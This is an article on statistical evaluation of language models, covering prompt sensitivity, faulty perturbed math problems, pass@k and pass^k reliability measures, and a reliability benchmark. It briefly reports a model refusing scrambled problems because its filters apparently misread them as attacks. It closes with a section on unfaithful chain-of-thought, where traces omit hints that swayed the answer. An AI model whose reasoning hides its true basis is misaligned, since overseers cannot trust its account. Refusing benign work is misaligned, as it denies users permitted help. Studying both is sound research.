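| Variant | Text | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The same text between the labels "QUESTION:" and "ANSWER:" | 33 |
| Order | "How many pencils does Mira have left if she gives 3 to each of her 5 friends after buying 4 boxes of 12?" | 33 |
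| Names and numbers | "Omar buys 5 boxes of 11 pens. He gives 2 pens to each of his 6 friends. How many pens does Omar have left?" | 43 |
| Irrelevant addition | "Mira has 6 pencils at home. She buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. She gives 3 pencils to each of her 5 friends. How many pencils does Mira have left?" | 33 |

Omar's problem takes the same two multiplications and one subtraction as Mira's, and neither problem involves carrying or borrowing. The tester can compare the size of the numbers with a measure from *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), which adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. Mira's 4, 12, 3 and 5 give 2.86, and Omar's 5, 11, 2 and 6 give 2.82. With 40 boxes of 125 pens and 30 pens for each of 50 friends, the measure would be 6.88, and a wrong answer could easily be an arithmetic slip.

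The last variant is faulty because the 6 pencils at home are relevant. Mira now has 39 pencils left, but 33 is still graded as correct, so a model that answers 39 gets a 0 and one that overlooks the new sentence gets a 1. Suppose 10 of the 100 additions in a test have a fault like this, and a model correctly solves 95% of both the sound and the faulty problems. It would score 95% on the originals and 85.5% with the additions. The tester might conclude that irrelevant details distract the model, when it actually lost those 9.5 points by correctly using relevant ones. Changing the sentence to "Mira's brother has 6 pencils at home" would repair the variant.

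In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used an automatic check that might catch such a fault. They reviewed a question by hand if fewer than two of the tested models gave the expected answer. The check would flag Mira's problem if nearly all the models answered 39, but it would miss the fault if just two answered 33 by mistake.

A similar flaw may affect some published labels. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tries to predict whether correct answers to competition problems will remain correct when the text is changed. Most labels in its competition data depended on an added premise that contradicted the problem, which may leave the problem with no correct answer. In all 20 cases where two of the four open models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, and the paper infers that robustness behaves like a property of the problem. Faulty variants would produce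 the same agreement, because every model that takes the added premise into account would fail on them.

### Layout and wording

Early experiments found that prompt layout can have very large effects on accuracy. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten sampled layouts per task and one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

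Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points with another layout. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between worked examples moved accuracy by as much as 30 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues studied wording on a larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. In one task, models had to write a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. These percentages fit 26 prompts, presumably one for each letter of the alphabet. Small differences would mean little with so few prompts, but a rise from 5 correct answers to 21 is too large for chance.

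In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid instructions that produced largely opposite rankings of the models. The most contradictory pair will look worse than it is, because a task with 240 paraphrases has 28,680 possible pairs and they scored each paraphrase on only 100 examples. Their measure of overall agreement is better evidence. It is 1 if all instructions produce the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and it was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks.

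### How much rigid grading explains

Some of these effects may come from the graders. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They graded the answers with conventional rules where possible, and also had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply matched the reference answer.

The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without looking at a written reply. One of the templates asked for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its first token are a poor guide to its choice.

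With the conventional method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range was probably 1.7.) For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with the conventional method and 0.92 with the judge.

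On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings as consistent as the judge's. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 points to 1.8, so better models do not explain the stability.

This objection weakens the early results considerably. Sclar and colleagues got their main figures by comparing option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on most of their tasks. In both experiments, a model could have chosen the right answer and still been marked wrong. But Hua and colleagues used different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the earlier variation they have explained.

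The paper's own data also show variation that better grading did not remove. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for only 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and for 68% of the mathematics problems. A stable average can hide such changes, as it can with repeated runs. For the four open models on GPQA Diamond, using the judge to grade answers raised the rank correlation from 0.15 to only 0.50.

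Those changes could be due to chance rather than to the models misunderstanding some of the wordings. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a new template could act much like a new seed and change whether a model correctly answers a question it solves about half the time. To separate the two explanations, a tester can sample several runs with each template. If answers differ as often between two runs of one template as between two templates, wording has no additional effect.

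Rigid grading can also be the right choice. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, a model that writes a sentence has failed for that purpose. The tester should then report wrong answers and unreadable answers separately.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the problems themselves. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. They ran 25 models, nearly all with greedy decoding. They also created GSM-NoOp, in which each question contains a clause that looks relevant but has no bearing on the answer. These are some of their results, in percent:

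| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models' scores fell less when only the names in a problem changed than when the numbers did. They also stress that Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on 50 test sets were more than 12 points apart, but that is about the usual gap among 50 scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, as Gemma2-9B's had.

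Whether a standard deviation of 3 points is surprising depends on the assumptions. If Gemma2-9B had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to critics that this is the wrong comparison, since a true reasoner would solve either every version of a simple problem or none, so its score would hardly vary. The variation shows that Gemma2-9B's success on some problems depended on the names or numbers, but it can't show that the new versions were harder for it than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions.

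Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight models' performance changed significantly between the original questions and the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers, so the difficulty had not stayed constant. After they adjusted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, it was not significant with any of four alternative prompts.

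A non-significant drop may still be real, because the comparison uses only 100 original questions. If Gemma2-9B's score on a set of 100 typically varies by 3 points, a drop of less than about 6 points would usually go undetected. It therefore seems that a general decline in scores from changing the numbers is unproven, and that the decline was large in only a few models.

Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the drops in accuracy are far too large to be chance. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

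Some clauses are less clearly irrelevant. Another question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the "if" as a request to leave out the donated items. A few such questions might explain part of o1-preview's 15-point drop, but they can't explain a drop of 60 points.

### Current reasoning models

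Changing the names and numbers in a problem now usually lowers a strong model's score by a few points at most. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems and found a drop of 1.3 points with written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reran three smaller models, whose scores fell by an average of 1.4 points with written reasoning and 4.3 points without it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) modified olympiad problems and found drops of 1.9 points for Grok 4 and 3.5 points each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

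Deeper changes to advanced problems lower models' scores more. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested 18 models on surface variants and on "kernel" variants, which alter the mathematics itself. The median drop was 10.3 points for kernel variants and 2.1 points for the most damaging kind of surface variant. Some of the 10.3 points may reflect a change in difficulty, because it's hard to keep advanced problems equally difficult when the mathematics changes.

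The same paper reports the capability-loss rate, the share of originally solved problems that the model misses on the variant. The median was 70% for kernel variants and 40% for surface variants. The 40% rate is high next to a drop of 2.1 points, but it may partly reflect random variation between runs. A model that solves each question 50% of the time will also miss about half of its solved problems when it sees exactly the same text again. A tester who reports how many answers "break" should therefore run the original twice and subtract the breakage between those two runs.

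*VAR-MATH* (2025) reports relative drops of up to 28.1% for leading models on variants of AIME problems. Its scoring rule gives credit only if a model solves every version of a problem, so scores would fall somewhat even if the new versions were no harder than the originals.

Irrelevant additions still lower scores, at least for smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting statements to mathematics problems in Bangla. Scores fell by between 14.2 and 19.9 points for reasoning models and by up to 40.7 points for other models. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. These results may not carry over to English or to the largest models.

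Golikov and colleagues made the most drastic changes. They applied 13 transformations to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, such as reversing the words, mixing two problems together letter by letter, or writing the text in a zigzag, and explained the rule to the model when necessary. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open models lost about half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

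The transformations probably make the problems harder, although the paper describes them as leaving the difficulty unchanged. The model has to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics, and it had only 32,000 tokens for both. Replies that reached the limit counted as failures. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore strong evidence of robustness, but the large losses of the open models could come from poor decoding, too few tokens or weaker reasoning. A tester could separate these causes by first asking each model only to restore the text, and then raising the token limit.

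### Sampling prompts as well as runs

Even valid variants with fair grading give slightly different scores, so the prompt is another source of uncertainty. Suppose a tester draws m prompts at random from those that users might plausibly write, and runs each of them K times on the same questions. Let s_prompt be the standard deviation between the prompts' long-run average scores, and s_run the standard deviation between runs of one prompt. The variance of the overall average is

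$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{m} + \frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{mK}$$

With deviations of 3 points between prompts and 5 points between runs, the standard errors are:

| Prompts (m) | Runs of each (K) | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | √(9 + 2.5) = 3.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | √(4.5 + 2.5) = 2.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | √(1.8 + 2.5) = 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | √(0.9 + 2.5) = 1.8 |
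| 1 | 100 | 100 | √(9 + 0.25) = 3.0 |

Ten runs over ten prompts are more informative than 100 runs of one prompt, because repeating a prompt never reduces the first part of the formula. A tester making a claim about one exact prompt can leave that part out. If the claim also covers other questions, the tester has to add the question term from the earlier formulas.

One run of each prompt gives the smallest standard error, but the tester can't separate variation between prompts from variation between runs. With at least two runs of each, the tester can correct for chance as with the solve rates, by subtracting s²_run/K from the variance of the prompts' averages. For example, if ten prompts with five runs each have averages with a variance of 14, and the variance between runs of the same prompt is 25, the estimated variance between prompts is 14 − 25/5 = 9, a standard deviation of 3 points.

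The deviation between prompts may be much smaller than 3 points. With the judge, most of the models that Hua and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge varied by about 1 point or less. If s_prompt is 1 and s_run is 5, running ten prompts once each instead of one prompt ten times lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.6, a modest improvement that requires no additional runs.

The formula applies to an instruction or layout that all the questions share, which can raise or lower every grade at once. If each question has its own paraphrase, good and bad wordings partly cancel out over the test. The tester should then treat the versions of a question as a group, as with several questions from one source. The sampled wordings also have to resemble the prompts people use. Twelve rewrites of one sentence by the same language model may be so similar that they understate the variation among real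 prompts.

A tester who compares two models should give both the same set of prompts. Sclar and colleagues found that layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so a single shared prompt can favour one model.

### The average, best or worst prompt

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the way to summarize a model's scores across prompts should depend on the use. They recommend the average, which measures how well the model does with a typical wording, to developers who present a new model. The best score matters to a company that will put one carefully chosen, fixed instruction into its product. If users write their own prompts, the company may also want the worst score, to know how badly an unlucky user could fare.

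On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score, which multiplies the best result by one minus the gap between the best and the average. Falcon's would be 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 32%. A steadier model with a best result of 60% and an average of 55% would get 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. The combined score is convenient for choosing a model for many purposes, but it doesn't show whether the best result or the average is low, so the tester should publish both.

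The scores of the best and worst prompts are easy to misjudge. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and the tester runs each once, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. By chance alone, the highest score will be about 7.7 points above the average and the lowest about 7.7 below. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the best prompt on one set of examples and measure it on another. The same precaution works for the worst prompt.

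The worst score also depends on how many prompts the tester tries, so it is hard to interpret without that number. If the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of ten will typically be 4.6 points below the average and the worst of 100 about 7.5. Some models drop much further. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 45.48 points more with its best. The score that 90% of prompts exceed is easier to compare between studies, though estimating it takes more than a handful of prompts.

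For the multiplication test, the tester could write ten instructions and use each for 100 of the 1,000 problems at every length. If true accuracy averages 95% and varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error at each length is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 points if all 1,000 problems use the same instruction.

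## Scoring how often a model succeeds every time

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in how consistently they solve each question. One might solve half the questions every time and never solve the others, while the other has a 50% chance on every question. Users can rely on the first model for the questions it solves, but they can't rely on the second on any question. Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), distinguish such models.

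### From a solve rate to pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model has a solve rate of p on a question and makes k independent attempts. All k succeed with probability p^k, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 minus the latter:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. In the 30-question example from earlier, where the solve rate was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on ten questions each, four attempts give

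$$\text{pass@}4 = \frac{0.9999 + 0.9375 + 0.3439}{3} = 76\%, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}4 = \frac{0.6561 + 0.0625 + 0.0001}{3} = 24\%$$

Other models with the same average accuracy would get other results:

| Solve rates on the 30 questions | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on ten each | 50% | 76% | 24% |
| 1 on half of them, 0 on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

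The tester has to calculate pass^k for each question before averaging. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that applying the formula to the overall average generally gives a different quantity. In this example, that would give 0.5⁴, or about 6%, for all three models.

As k rises, pass@k goes up and pass^k goes down. For the model in the middle row, pass^k is 36% with two attempts, 14% with eight and 6% with 16. It falls because any question the model sometimes fails will eventually produce a failure, not because the model gets worse with repetition. Even a solve rate of 0.99 gives a pass^k of 96% for k = 4, 85% for k = 16 and 37% for k = 100. A pass^k score is therefore hard to interpret without its k, and one model's pass^4 isn't comparable with another's pass^16.

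Both formulas require independent attempts, so a tester must not count replays of one seed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes another mistake, counting a single program's test cases as separate attempts. A program that passes nine of its ten test cases counts as one failed attempt.

### Estimating both from a limited number of attempts

Testers don't know the solve rate, only that c of n attempts succeeded. With nine successes in ten, it is tempting to put the observed share into the formula and get 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The standard estimate instead uses the share of all possible groups of four attempts that contain no failure:

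$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{126}{210} = 0.60$$

The symbol in the denominator stands for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. To check the result, note that a random group of four has a 4 in 10 chance of including the one failure, and so a 6 in 10 chance of containing only successes. The 0.66 is higher because it allows the same successful attempt to count more than once.

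This matters most for questions that a model solves about half the time. If the true solve rate is 0.5 and the tester makes ten attempts, the simple method gives a pass^4 of 10.2% on average, although the true value is 6.25%. The standard estimate is unbiased, which means that it averages exactly 6.25%. For pass@k, the corresponding estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If a model succeeds in all six attempts at a question, its estimated pass^4 is 100%. But a model that solves the question 61% of the time would also succeed in all six attempts about 5% of the time, and its true pass^4 is only 14%. Averaging over many questions makes the overall score more precise, but not the estimate for any single question. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends at least 3 × k attempts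 per question, which is 12 for pass^4.

A tester can check whether a change made a system more reliable by looking at which tasks it started or stopped solving consistently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every attempt succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. If 12 tasks became consistently solved after an update and 3 no longer were, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

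### From writing code to serving customers

The measure pass@k became popular through research on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave OpenAI's Codex models 164 problems and used unit tests to check whether their programs produced the right outputs. One version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of them.

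A user benefits from the higher figure only if there is a way to identify the correct program. When Chen and colleagues selected one of the 100 programs by average token probability, without running the tests, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems. They also found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. Settings that maximize pass@k can therefore make individual answers less reliable.

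*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a later success doesn't undo a wrong refund. It tested language models as agents, systems that can take actions, for a fictional shop and a fictional airline. GPT-4 played the customers, and the agent could look up and change orders or bookings. A program then checked that the final database matched the only correct outcome and that the agent had given the customer the required information.

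The best agent, which used GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the 115 shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so much of the variation probably came from how the customers worded their messages. The score therefore combines consistency on identical input with consistency across different wordings of the same request, which a tester may want to measure separately. Mistakes or ambiguities in the simulated customers' instructions also caused 4 of the 40 failures checked.

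Newer tests often report both measures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents three times on each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% (pass@3) and every time on 31% (pass^3). On another group of 18, it failed every attempt, so both scores and the gap between them were zero. A small gap therefore indicates reliable success only when the scores are high.

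### Allowing some failures

A single failure in 16 attempts has the same effect on pass^16 as 16 failures. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced G-Pass@k, which has a threshold τ for the share of attempts that must succeed. It is the probability that at least τk of k attempts are correct, rounding τk up to a whole number:

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

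Each term is the probability that exactly j of k randomly chosen attempts are correct. The tester averages the results over all questions, as before. With seven successes in ten attempts, k = 4 and τ = 0.75, the terms for three and four correct answers are 105/210 and 35/210, which add up to 0.67. At τ = 1, only the last term remains, which is pass^4, or 0.17. When τ is close to 0, a single success is enough and the measure becomes pass@4, which is 1 here because there are only three failures.

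Liu and colleagues made 48 attempts at each question in LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems, and calculated the measure for k = 16. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 80.8 | 73.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9 | 47.3 | 31.0 |
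| Mistral Large (2411) | 39.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 |

The two DeepSeek models are 3 points apart at the lowest threshold but 16.5 points apart at the highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro starts far ahead of Mistral Large but falls slightly behind as the threshold rises. Results at a single threshold would not show these differences, so the whole curve is worth reporting. Liu and colleagues also propose a single summary score, mG-Pass@k, which averages the results for all thresholds above one half.

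They interpret the falling scores as a sign that reasoning is unstable. The fall alone is weak evidence for that, because scores fall for any model that solves some problems only some of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was 81.1% accurate with greedy decoding. If it had that same chance of solving every problem, it would succeed on all 16 attempts about 3.5% of the time. It scored 69.5%, so it solved most of these problems nearly every time.

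In another experiment, they trained a small model on mathematics problems, with and without repeated exposure to the test questions. The exposure raised its greedy accuracy, but the gap between greedy accuracy and pass^16 grew from 5 points to between 18 and 26. Some growth would be likely anyway, because a model with low accuracy can only have a small gap. Still, a model that has seen the test can score much higher in one greedy run than when it must succeed in all 16 sampled runs.

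### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test that requires success both across repeated attempts and across variants of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that test the same simple skill. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Seventy-nine families include images, and the other 57 are text only.

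Each original prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and failing it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers then wrote variants of each prompt and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. Four people tried each original prompt, and if fewer than three succeeded, the researchers removed the prompt and its whole family of variants. They dropped another 115 families after a quality check. Finally, they removed one variant from each remaining family, usually the easiest unless the check had found a fault in another.

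They tested 18 models without tools and made six attempts at every prompt. If c_j is the number of correct answers to prompt j, the main score for a family is

$$\text{family pass}^{\wedge}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A family's score estimates the probability that all 16 answers are correct when the model answers each of the four prompts four times. The test's score is the average over the 136 families. If a model answers three of the prompts correctly all six times and the fourth five times, the family's score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 0.33. If it answers the fourth correctly only three times, the family's score is zero.

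The five best models had a pass@1 of 96–98% but an average family pass^4 of 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest of the 18 models, at 18.6%. Small differences in pass@1 became much larger in family pass^4. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of Claude's failures were refusals, and counting those as correct would have raised its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

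### Where the failures fall

A model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The table compares the actual results with two predictions, in percent. The first is pass@1 to the power of 16, which assumes that all 16 answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. The second is the measured pass^4 for single prompts, raised to the power of 4, which assumes that the four prompts in a family are independent.

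| Model | pass@1 | Predicted from independent answers | Predicted from independent prompts | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70.1 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 64.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59.4 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 48.7 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Average | 96.9 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 85.8 |

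Most of the difference between 60.4% and 85.8% disappears once the prediction allows some prompts to be harder than others. Failures therefore concentrate much more on particular prompts, which a model tends to get wrong repeatedly, than on particular families. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the best models fail, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability. Their evidence is that failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing similar ones, and that these models almost always get at least one of the 16 answers in a family right. But one correct answer doesn't show that the model can solve the other three prompts in the family. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. For GPT-6.2 Astra,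 pass@4 and pass^4 on single prompts were 97.9% and 97.5%. It apparently failed about 11 prompts on nearly every attempt and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest, so its remaining failures are better described as specific weaknesses than as unreliability between runs.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. It may contain a detail that current models often misread, or it may be harder. People tried only the original prompts, so nobody knows how they would have done on the variants. An incorrect reference answer would produce the same pattern. A language model that reviewed the failures flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly defensible, but the share could be higher for the best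 models because they have few other failures.

### Choosing questions that models have failed

These scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary simple questions. Suppose older models fail 200 of 10,000 everyday questions, and a tester builds a test from those 200. A new model that scores 90% on it has failed 20 questions, or 0.2% of the original 10,000. It may also fail some of the other 9,800, which aren't on the test.

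The selection also favours questions that models fail occasionally, and pass^k penalizes occasional failures heavily. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error in their 20 combined attempts, and the question would qualify. Some older models are at an extra disadvantage against newer ones because their own errors determined which questions stayed in the test. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting the questions.

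Future versions will probably have the same bias. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new model still has them. But measuring how reliable a model will be in a product requires a random sample of its users' requests.

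On the original prompts in the final test, people without tools were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had removed the prompts that people found hardest. The top 12 models each had a pass@1 above 90.8% on the full test. Nobody measured a family pass^4 for people, but someone with a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time.

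### Why images cause most errors, and when more reasoning helps

A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as misperceptions of an image, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Of the 303 counting failures, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element.

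The share is high partly because 58% of the prompts contain images, but models also did worse on those prompts. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83–97% on text-only families and 64–89% on families with images. In a larger set of candidate prompts, people were instead most accurate on visual tasks and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, where it is easy to make copying or counting mistakes.

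More reasoning raised scores mainly on tasks that a model can work through in text. When Kelly and colleagues increased Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Across the 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points for following strict constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects in images. This is probably because a model can recheck a calculation in its trace, but a longer trace does little to help if the model misperceived an object.

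A small amount of reasoning was often enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored about the same at low effort as at their highest setting. In ReasonBENCH, more effort did not reliably improve average scores, but the results differ partly because the measures differ. Between low and high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass@1 rose by 4.7 points, while its family pass^4 rose by 17.4 points.

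### Matching the measure to the use

A tester should use pass@k when one success is enough and something can check the answers with little effort, as in programming with thorough unit tests or searching for a proof that Lean can verify. k should match the number of attempts the user can run. Without a checker, pass@k shows only that a correct answer was among the attempts.

When a task recurs and its failures are serious or hard to notice, pass^k is the better measure. An airline needs its agent to apply the same baggage rule correctly for every customer, and a hospital might need software to give the same result each time it extracts a dose from a certain kind of record. If a system takes a majority vote among several answers, G-Pass@k with a threshold just above one half better matches how the system is used.

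Neither measure directly predicts success on a sequence of different tasks. In the 30-question example, the chance of solving one randomly chosen question four times is 24%, but the chance of solving four separately chosen questions once each is 0.5⁴, or 6%. Rojas warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy could fail most tasks with many steps. If every step has the same chance of success and one error ruins the task, the model is more likely to fail than succeed once a task reaches 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 steps at 98%. This calculation depends on the accuracy of every step, so a high pass^4 on one step would not be enough.

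High-volume uses require far more reliability than a pass^4 score can establish. For a 95% chance of no failures in 1,000 independent requests, a model needs a solve rate of about 99.995%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 58,000 attempts without a failure.

The multiplication test gives the model each problem only once, so it provides no estimate of pass^4. If pass@1 is 95%, pass^4 could be anywhere from 81%, if all problems are equally hard, to 95%, if the model always fails the same problems and always solves the rest. To narrow this range, the tester could choose 100 of the problems at random and give each to the model 12 times.

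## Testing the written reasoning

Giving a model each of those 100 multiplication problems 12 times would also produce 12 traces for each problem. Every line of a trace might be correct even if the model reached its answer another way and wrote the working to match. Checking the arithmetic can't rule this out, because it only tests whether the trace is correct, and faithfulness depends on what determined the answer.

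Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. They plant something in the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, or they change the trace and check whether the answer changes. A trace can fail the first kind of test and pass the second. For example, a model whose prompt includes "A professor thinks the answer is B" may write a one-sided argument that causes it to answer B, without mentioning the professor.

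### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the first kind, the cue test, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues shifted models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, but the traces never mentioned them.

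Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

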